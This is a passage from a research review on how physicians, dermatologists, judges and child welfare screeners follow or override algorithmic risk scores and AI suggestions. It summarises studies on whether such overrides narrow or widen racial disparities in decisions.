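Following the labels made them look more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, these treatment rates imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" ones, because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared recoveries by label would have concluded that the system was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients. But the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which provided very little evidence for the second comparison.

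This is a form of confirmation bias, in which people mostly collect evidence where they expect their belief to hold. This bias doesn't fully explain the second experiment, because the average physician there left about six "highly sensitive" patients and 19 "less sensitive" ones untreated and could see most of them recover anyway.

Physicians' opinions of AI didn't predict how they used the labels. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

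The physicians may have been sensible to defer to the system. They knew nothing about the disease, had no medical histories to consult, and may have assumed that someone had already validated the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges in its discussion that the experiments can't fully separate a bias from reasonable deference. Such deference could excuse the treatment decisions, at least early on, but it is harder to excuse the final ratings that way, because the physicians were asked what they had learned about the drug.

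These experiments show that errors can persist despite evidence against them. They don't show a disparity between groups, because the labels were unrelated to race, sex or any other demographic characteristic. If a real system's mistaken labels were correlated with group membership, the same behaviour could deny one group a useful drug while producing records that seemed to justify the decision.

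### Equally accurate advice that widened a gap

In the hiring and emergency experiments, and in much of the rental one, the bias came from the system. The clearest evidence that people can widen a gap by themselves comes from dermatology. Skin disease can look different on light and dark skin. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin.

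Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries, along with some trainees and other doctors. The doctors looked at photographs and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. If none matched the AI's suggestion, they could make the suggestion their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. They then learned the correct answer. The main AI system was right 47% of the time and was about equally accurate on light and dark skin.

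Even without AI, doctors were less accurate on dark skin. The table shows how often their leading diagnosis was correct. The accuracy figures are for the eight main diseases in the experiment, and the unaided gaps are for all the images.

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Accuracy with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Gap between light and dark skin without AI | 5 points | 3 points |
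| Effect of AI on the gap | No significant widening | 5 points wider |

The AI helped both kinds of doctor, but it widened the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 percentage points. About a third of the images showed dark skin, so these physicians' accuracy must have risen by very roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark.

Wrong suggestions are unlikely to be the main cause. When the AI was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion less than 2% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Doctors followed wrong suggestions more often when all of their own answers were also wrong. In those cases, dermatologists made the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14% of the time, but this didn't change accuracy because their original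 diagnoses were already wrong.

The system offered correct suggestions about equally often for light and dark skin, and the primary-care physicians had slightly more mistakes to correct on dark skin. If they still gained less there, they were probably overriding correct suggestions more often. The wider gap would then come mainly from detrimental overrides rather than detrimental adherence. This fits Groh and colleagues' suggestion that generalists may know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. Without the system's help, primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 percentage points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their list when the skin was dark.

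Wrong advice did little damage here, although it had a lot of influence in the other experiments. One reason is that the doctors committed themselves to an answer before seeing the AI's, which protects against anchoring. They could also add a suggestion to their list without giving up their first choice. Feedback also seems to have worked better than it did for the physicians with the fictitious drug. Some doctors used an artificially improved system that was right 84% of the time. On images where the two systems made the same suggestion, primary-care physicians accepted it 61% of the time from the better system and 54% from the ordinary one, although nobody had told them how accurate either was. Dermatologists accepted it 47% and 40% of the time, respectively. Doctors can learn how often a system is right more easily when they see the correct answer after every case than when they have to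 work it out from recovery rates.

A single photograph gives a doctor much less information than an appointment does, and in practice some patients would get a second opinion. Primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to say they would refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist. These referrals might make up for some of the missed diagnoses, but patients would also wait longer.

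#### Later studies of assisted accuracy

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched for studies comparing how accurately doctors or medical students diagnose skin conditions on light and dark skin, and found 16 as of June 2026. Only the study by Groh and colleagues included AI assistance. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 of the 16 studies, higher in three and about the same in two. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin.

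Reviews of narrower questions have found similar gaps in the evidence. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, found only one set of results for dermatologists working with AI. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, notes that studies of magnified skin images rarely report accuracy separately by skin type. So it is unclear whether the 5-point widening would appear with current systems or in other areas of medicine.

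Real systems may well produce larger disparities than the one in the experiment, which was unusually consistent in its accuracy across skin tones. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that AI systems tend to be more accurate on lighter skin. Patients with dark skin would then be affected both by less accurate suggestions and by doctors accepting fewer of the correct ones. Suppose a system suggests a correct diagnosis that the doctor had missed for 40 of every 100 patients, and the doctor accepts 25% of these suggestions for light skin but only 15% for dark skin. That produces 10 extra correct diagnoses for patients with light skin and 6 for patients with dark skin. If the system finds only 30 such diagnoses per 100 patients with dark skin, the 6 falls to 4.5. Making the system equally accurate would bring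 the number back to 6, but closing the remaining gap of 4 depends on the doctor recognising good advice as readily on dark skin as on light.

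## Judges who depart from risk scores

The skin-disease experiment used photographs, so no patient's treatment depended on the doctors' answers. Judges in the United States use risk scores in real cases, and their decisions can put people in jail. Researchers have studied whether judges depart from these scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and whether unequal departures are a sign of bias.

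### How a risk score reaches a judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may require the defendant to post money bail to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 Kentucky case in which a judge set bail at $7,500. The defendant could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

Many states use a score to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky's score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. Having another case pending added 7 points, an earlier misdemeanour conviction added 2, and having no verified means of support added 1, so a defendant with only these risk factors scored 10. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court employee calculated the score and told the judge the risk level but not the score, usually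 by phone. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

At first, Kentucky's judges received only this prediction. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate score. It made no recommendation for high scores. Judges only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk", to override the recommendation. Some other places also recommend detaining high-risk defendants, so judges there can be either harsher or more lenient than the recommendation.

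A judge may accept a prediction but override the recommendation because it seems too lenient. About 90% of Kentucky's defendants had low or moderate scores, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the recommendation to release without money bail would have had to cover only scores below 4. The legislature chose a cutoff of 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

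### A recommendation that helped white defendants more

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the new law to measure how judges respond to a recommendation. Judges had access to the same risk levels before and after June 2011, but only low-risk and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation, so high-risk defendants served as a comparison group. If lenient bail (release without money bail) became more common only for the other two groups, the recommendation was probably the cause.

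| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Lenient bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
| Increase due to the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |

Both groups benefited, but white defendants gained almost twice as much. When Albright analysed both groups together, the difference was 8.0 percentage points. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 points, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

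If judges had granted lenient bail whenever it was recommended and required money bail from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because they had high scores more often. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from judges departing from the recommendations.

The recommendation may not have caused the whole effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright's 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, it puts the increase in lenient decisions for defendants just below the cutoff at 30% to 40%, down from almost 50% in the earlier version.

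#### The same judge or different judges

A statewide racial gap in how often judges follow lenient recommendations can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one judge hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows the lenient recommendation for 60% of each group. A second judge hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants and follows it for 40% of each group. Together, the two judges follow it for 56% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants.

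Most of the 8-point difference in Kentucky seems to have arisen because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful more than 30% are. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for every additional 10 points in the Black share of that judge's defendants.

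Most of the statewide difference in overrides therefore did not come from individual judges treating defendants differently by race. Black defendants still benefited less from the law, and race may have influenced how strict the judges were. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that those in more racially mixed places expected the recommendation to give them less protection from criticism if a released defendant committed a crime. Urban judges may also be less responsive to the recommendations for other reasons. The link between a judge's response and the Black share of defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural.

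#### What the judges may have known

Judges may also have known something about the defendants that the score left out. Demeanour is an unlikely explanation, because judges in Kentucky usually decided without seeing the defendant. Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had also received lenient bail at similar rates before the law took effect. If judges had information that made Black defendants look riskier, a gap would probably have existed already.

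This doesn't rule out the explanation. Suppose judges had been giving lenient bail to the safest 30% of each group, and the recommendation encouraged them to extend it to the next 20%. If the groups differed only among those riskier defendants, the difference would not have affected decisions until the law changed. Albright's estimates also cover bail decisions, not defendants' later behavior, so they can't show how many overrides were detrimental.

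### Departures at sentencing

Departures are even harder to interpret at sentencing, where judges can consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges departed from its recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the study found a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones.

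In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) notes that the comparison was with other defendants who had the same risk score. Discretion can also help some groups and harm others. If Virginia's judges had always followed the score, young people would have received longer sentences. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but still think that someone so young deserves a lighter punishment.

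Nothing similar could justify giving someone a longer sentence because of their race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the pattern may reflect bias against Black defendants, which seems plausible. But two defendants with the same risk score can differ in ways that legitimately affect a sentence, such as how serious their crimes were.

#### Judges who never use the score

Unequal departures may also be unrelated to the score. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing tool in 2020, and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed so much from the tool that judges saw only a small box. For people with a low or high risk of reoffending, the box contained a suggestion to get more information, typically a report on the defendant's background.

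Pruss blames this on the changes to the tool, differing local habits about when to order reports, and poor communication with judges. Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain it, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. The commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

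Suppose a judge who never looks at the score gives lenient sentences to 60% of low-risk white defendants and 50% of low-risk Black defendants. If the tool recommends leniency for all of them, the judge will appear to override it for 40% of the white defendants and 50% of the Black defendants, even though the gap in leniency would have been the same without the tool. Override rates alone don't distinguish this judge from one who reads the recommendation and rejects it more often for Black defendants. The Kentucky study measures how decisions changed, which makes it possible to distinguish the two.

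### Judges whose overrides beat the algorithm

To find out whether judges override for good reasons, researchers need to know how the defendants would have behaved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated this for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

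Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because strict judges release only the safest people and would look better on a simple count of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's released defendants miss court or get arrested more often than the algorithm's would, the judge's departures made the decisions worse.

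The selective labels problem arises here too, because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. The researchers got around it by using the court's rotating shifts, which assign defendants to judges almost at random, so judges see similar defendants. Suppose the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Among these defendants, one judge releases 80%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 14% of those released do. Extending this trend to a judge who releases the whole group, as the algorithm would, gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15% for the algorithm.

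The answer depends heavily on this extrapolation. Without any assumptions about the missing outcomes, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges in the city release nearly everyone with a low score, so the extrapolation usually doesn't have to extend far.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random. The journal version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports the same 90% and 10% figures.

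The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference seems to have been their use of information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after someone else on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

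This is a reason to doubt that judges' extra information usually justifies their overrides. But 10% of the 62 judges is only about six people, and the individual estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Arrests are also a flawed measure of crime, though the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing. The results were also similar across racial groups.

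A judge's overrides can be poor without being biased, for example if the judge overrides at random for everyone. According to Angelova and colleagues, the best judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, so better judgment and smaller disparities can go together. In New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race. They attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment of people who would have behaved the same way if released. Their estimate covers release decisions in general, but researchers could use the same approach to study overrides.

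More pressure on judges doesn't seem to improve their overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. This fits Albright's idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is riskier for a judge during a campaign.

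### Experiments with risk scores

Imai and colleagues (2023) ran the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. In a randomly selected subset of 1,891 cases, they gave a judge the result of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score based on nine factors. Researchers in the studies above could not control which judges saw a score.

Randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 similar cases with it. Without the score, the judge releases 560 people who stay out of trouble and 140 who don't. With it, the numbers are 580 and 140. Nobody knows how many of the people in jail would have stayed out of trouble, but if $N$ people in each set would stay out of trouble when released, the judge wrongly detained $N-560$ without the score and $N-580$ with it. The judge therefore wrongly detained 20 fewer people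 with the score, whatever $N$ is. The same calculation can be done separately for Black and white defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time when the score was available. But access to the score did not significantly change false positive or false negative rates, either overall or within any race.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial racial difference. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes, so with half of the cases in each arm and two racial groups of equal size, the margin of error for a difference between the groups would be about 8 percentage points. A true difference as large as Kentucky's would have only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance, and a lower chance if the groups were unequal in size.

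A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because that study compared them at the same release rate, which removes the effect of a harsh cutoff. A judge can be worse than a score at ranking defendants by risk and still do better overall by ignoring its unnecessarily strict recommendations.

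#### Predictions in the laboratory

Researchers running a laboratory experiment decide what each participant sees, so they can remove the judge's extra information. In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), some participants predicted defendants' behaviour with a risk score and others without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that those who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but were still significantly less accurate than the score itself. On average, they would have done better to follow it.

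Seeing the risk score lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. This difference makes it less likely that private information alone explains unequal responses to scores. However, the participants weren't judges, and nobody was jailed because of their predictions. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues from the same year, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice.

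### Which designs answer which objections

Unequal overrides are weak evidence of bias on their own, but the designs have different strengths.

| Design | Judges may know more than the score | Courts have different defendants | Outcomes are missing for detained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people with the same score | Not answered | Answered only by comparing people within each court | Not answered |
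| Comparing decisions before and after a new recommendation | Partly answered, if the judges' knowledge stayed the same | Answered by allowing each judge a separate response | Not answered |
| Near-random assignment of judges | Answered, because useful knowledge lowers a judge's misconduct rate | Answered within one court | Answered if the extrapolation is sound |
| Giving judges the score at random | Answered for the effect of the score | Answered | Answered for changes in error rates |
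| Laboratory experiment | Answered, because researchers control the information | Answered | Avoided by using past cases with known outcomes |

Even a design that meets all three objections may not measure bias in overrides. The randomised trial shows what happens when a judge gets a score, but not why the judge rejected a recommendation. A study would come closer to measuring bias if it combined near-random assignment with separate counts of corrective and detrimental overrides for each race, but it would need many cases per judge. Outside the courts, overrides don't always work against Black people. Pruss cites research on child welfare in which overrides narrowed a racial gap.

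### How much risk scores change decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no sign that judges follow scores blindly and note that the Virginia score's influence declined over time. Kentucky is a partial exception, because even the revised estimate of the recommendation's effect is large.

The evidence behind this conclusion is mixed. Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would mean, for example, a fall in incarceration from 40% to about 30%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of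 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also found few high-quality studies.

Nearly all of this research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools. Most of those tools add up points from a short list of facts, as Kentucky's did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so there is little evidence on whether judges would respond differently to more accurate but less transparent scores.

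## Child welfare screeners who depart from risk scores

In several of the court studies, judges' departures from a risk score left Black defendants worse off. Child welfare studies have mostly found the opposite, at least when they compare screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced.

### How a report is screened

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). They can't visit every family, so staff must decide, often within minutes, whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Screening out a child in danger may leave the child to suffer more harm. Screening in a family without good reason puts it through an intrusive and sometimes traumatic investigation, which can be the first step towards foster care.

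Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool draws on county records about the people named in a report, such as earlier reports, criminal cases and use of public services. Its first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would enter foster care, in both cases within two years. It scored every child in the family from 1 to 20 on both predictions, and the call worker saw the highest of these scores. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, and the call worker then needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

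Call workers can also look up the records themselves, and they know what the caller has alleged. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so studies of the tool exclude those reports. Because the tool gives a score rather than an explicit recommendation, researchers usually treat a high score or a flag as a recommendation to investigate.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

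For more than a year after the launch, some of the displayed scores were wrong because the software sometimes retrieved a zero for a type of record, as if the family had no history of that kind. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, identified the wrong scores by recalculating them from the correct records and comparing the results with what workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 and found that most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

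Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the score blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Investigations seemed to support these decisions, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

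This pattern doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors. Workers who read the records and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern, because families whose displayed scores were too low had more worrying records than those scores suggested. But workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Among reports whose recalculated score warranted a mandatory flag, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

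Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that should not have been flagged, so they overrode wrong flags somewhat more often than flags in general. In a longer paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones. The flag multiplied the odds of screening in by about 2.4, and investigations of the wrongly flagged reports seemed less likely to lead to services. This suggests that wrong flags led workers to make some worse decisions, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged reports, and the increase in screening in did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

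The 2022 paper also found that the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than other families with the same recalculated score, so workers may have been responding to real danger rather than to the error. The fault was also unusually easy to work around because the correct information was still in the records. If a score is misleading because police or doctors report some families more readily than others, checking the records won't reveal the problem.

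The racial gap in screening rates changed little. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch the rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. In the 2022 analysis, which selected reports differently, the rate fell from 68% to 62% for reports involving a Black child and from 59% to 53% for other reports, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. If the county had investigated the same share of reports but chosen them by score alone, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

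### The algorithm's gap and the workers' gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, made a similar comparison with data up to May 2018. They assumed that the algorithm, acting alone, would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more, and they used corrected scores throughout. Shortly before they were due to present the paper, the county told them that their data contained errors, including identity numbers shared by more than one child. They reran the whole analysis with new data and different rules for excluding reports, and published the results in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

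| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, Black and white children screened in | 71% and 51% | 68% and 50% |
| Workers with the tool | 62% and 53% | 50% and 43% |
| Workers before the tool | 53% and 41% | 51% and 43% |
| Gap, algorithm alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Gap, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap, workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
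| Accuracy, algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

In both datasets, the gap in workers' decisions was less than half what it would have been under the algorithm. The comparison is slightly biased against the algorithm, because in the new data, following it would have meant investigating about 59% of Black and white children, while workers investigated only about 47%. But Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap for workers at every cutoff they tried from 10 to 20, and so did Fogliato and colleagues when they held the overall rate constant.

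It is less clear that the tool narrowed the gap that existed before it. In the new data, the gap shrank only slightly, from 7.8 points to 7.1. However, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool reduced disparities in screening decisions. They compared changes over time between groups, which can account for some of the other things that changed. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool.

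#### How the gap narrowed

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that, in the original data, workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children when the algorithm would have screened them in. But the algorithm would also have screened in many more Black children, so workers had more chances to do this. The comparison changes when these decisions are counted as a share of the children in each group whom the algorithm would have screened in.

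| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would screen in | 71% | 51% |
| Share of these whom workers screened out | 31% | 35% |
| Algorithm would screen out | 29% | 49% |
| Share of these whom workers screened in | 45% | 40% |

Workers were slightly more likely to investigate Black children in both cases. If they had overridden the algorithm at the same rates for both groups, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9. Black children's higher scores within each category may explain some of the difference. But Fogliato and colleagues found that, at the same score, reports involving a Black child had about 1.5 times the odds of being investigated, both before and after the launch.

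So the gap narrowed because workers departed from the algorithm often and in both directions, not because they were more willing to override it to spare Black families an investigation. As the four recruiters showed, even random overrides can narrow a gap this way. Workers may still have had good reasons for their overrides, but the size of the gap can't show that.

#### What workers said about the score

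To find out why workers departed from the score, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Some departures were clearly based on information the score didn't reflect. One worker wanted to screen out a report with the highest possible score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a low-scoring family because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and there had been a similar allegation before. GroupLens (2022), summarizing the research, describes a worker who dismissed a parent's ten-year-old prison record as no longer relevant.

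Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Private therapy, for example, does not appear in county records. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for it could reduce racial disparities without anyone considering race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

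Some workers considered race, mainly because they thought people were too quick to report Black families. Five caseworkers said they took this into account. One showed the researchers the case of a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had known about the problem for years without reporting it.

These interviews make it plausible that many overrides were sensible, but they took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed the workers the figures on race before asking how they kept decisions fair, which may have encouraged flattering explanations.

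#### Did the smaller gap cost accuracy?

The algorithm alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data, but the workers were 2 points more accurate in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which is better, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

The accuracy measure counts an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and counts screening out as correct if neither happened. But an investigation can itself lead to foster care, and a call from a vindictive ex-partner counts as a new report. Workers also told the researchers that they were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge, rather than trying to predict foster care. Tossing a coin would score 50% on this measure, about the same as the workers and the algorithm,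 so the measure is a poor guide to how well either protects children.

The difference in accuracy between Black and white children was more stable. In the new data it was 5.8 points for workers and 13.6 for the algorithm, almost the same as in the original data. By this measure, which has the same flaws, workers' decisions were also more even across groups.

### A field experiment in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided some of these problems by randomising access to a similar tool and measuring its effects with hospital records. Their experiment ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted foster care within two years. They didn't have to look at it, and no score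 triggered an investigation. The teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, and combined them into an index of harm. Access to the tool lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, though this result on its own was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. The result for the index held up when they combined the outcomes in several other ways, although the evidence was weaker for the simplest count of visits (p = 0.10).

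The tool achieved this without making workers follow the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and no more of the high-scoring ones when they could see the score, so an analyst who measured only adherence would have concluded that the tool had no effect. Instead, workers seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate at any given score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children whom the teams screened out also came to less harm later when the teams had the tool. The teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and changes over time slightly more often, so perhaps workers spent less time piecing together a family's history and had more time to think about the current allegation.

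#### The racial gap among low-risk children

Without the tool, Black children were about 20 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children. The gap was wider among children with below-median risk scores, at 43 points in the main regression, although the paper's text gives 60. With the tool, the regression estimate of the gap among these low-risk children fell by 40 points, to about 2.

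That would be a remarkable improvement, but the estimate is very imprecise. The experiment included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group compared had just 23, so a different decision about one child would change that group's investigation rate by about 4 points. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 75 points for the reduction. The reduction was not statistically significant in the analysis Grimon and Mills had preregistered, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting children at the median. It was also not significant when they added hospital records to identify more Black children. Across all risk levels, the gap narrowed by 13 points, but this change was not significant either.

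The direction of the effect was the same in nearly every version, so the tool may well have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Low-scoring Black children did not come to noticeably more harm as a result, but there were so few of them that the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups. As in Allegheny County, workers using the tool produced smaller gaps between groups than the algorithm alone would have.

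### Why these results differ from those in courts

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers compared. The table shows how much worse Black people fared than others, in percentage points. Faring worse means receiving lenient bail less often in Kentucky and being investigated more often at the two child welfare agencies.

| | People alone | Algorithm alone | People with the algorithm |
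|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges | About 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Allegheny County workers, new data | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| Colorado teams | 20 | More than 7 | 7 |

Kentucky's judges ended up with a wider gap than either they or the recommendations would have produced alone. Allegheny County's workers had a narrower gap than the algorithm, mainly because the algorithm's was so wide, but their gap hardly changed from their own earlier decisions. A study that made only one of these comparisons could find either that people reduce disparities or that they have almost no effect. Only the Colorado experiment suggests a large improvement over people alone, and that estimate is the least precise.

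Kentucky's gap also came mostly from differences between judges in different places. Each child welfare study covers a single county agency, so differences between places can't produce a gap in its results.

#### Information and training

Kentucky judges decided after a short phone call, whereas workers in Allegheny County had the caller's account and could check the records behind the score. In Colorado, the tool deliberately left out the current allegation, and workers knew this, so they knew what they could add. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour may have been essential. But extra information isn't enough by itself. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied had some and still did worse than the algorithm.

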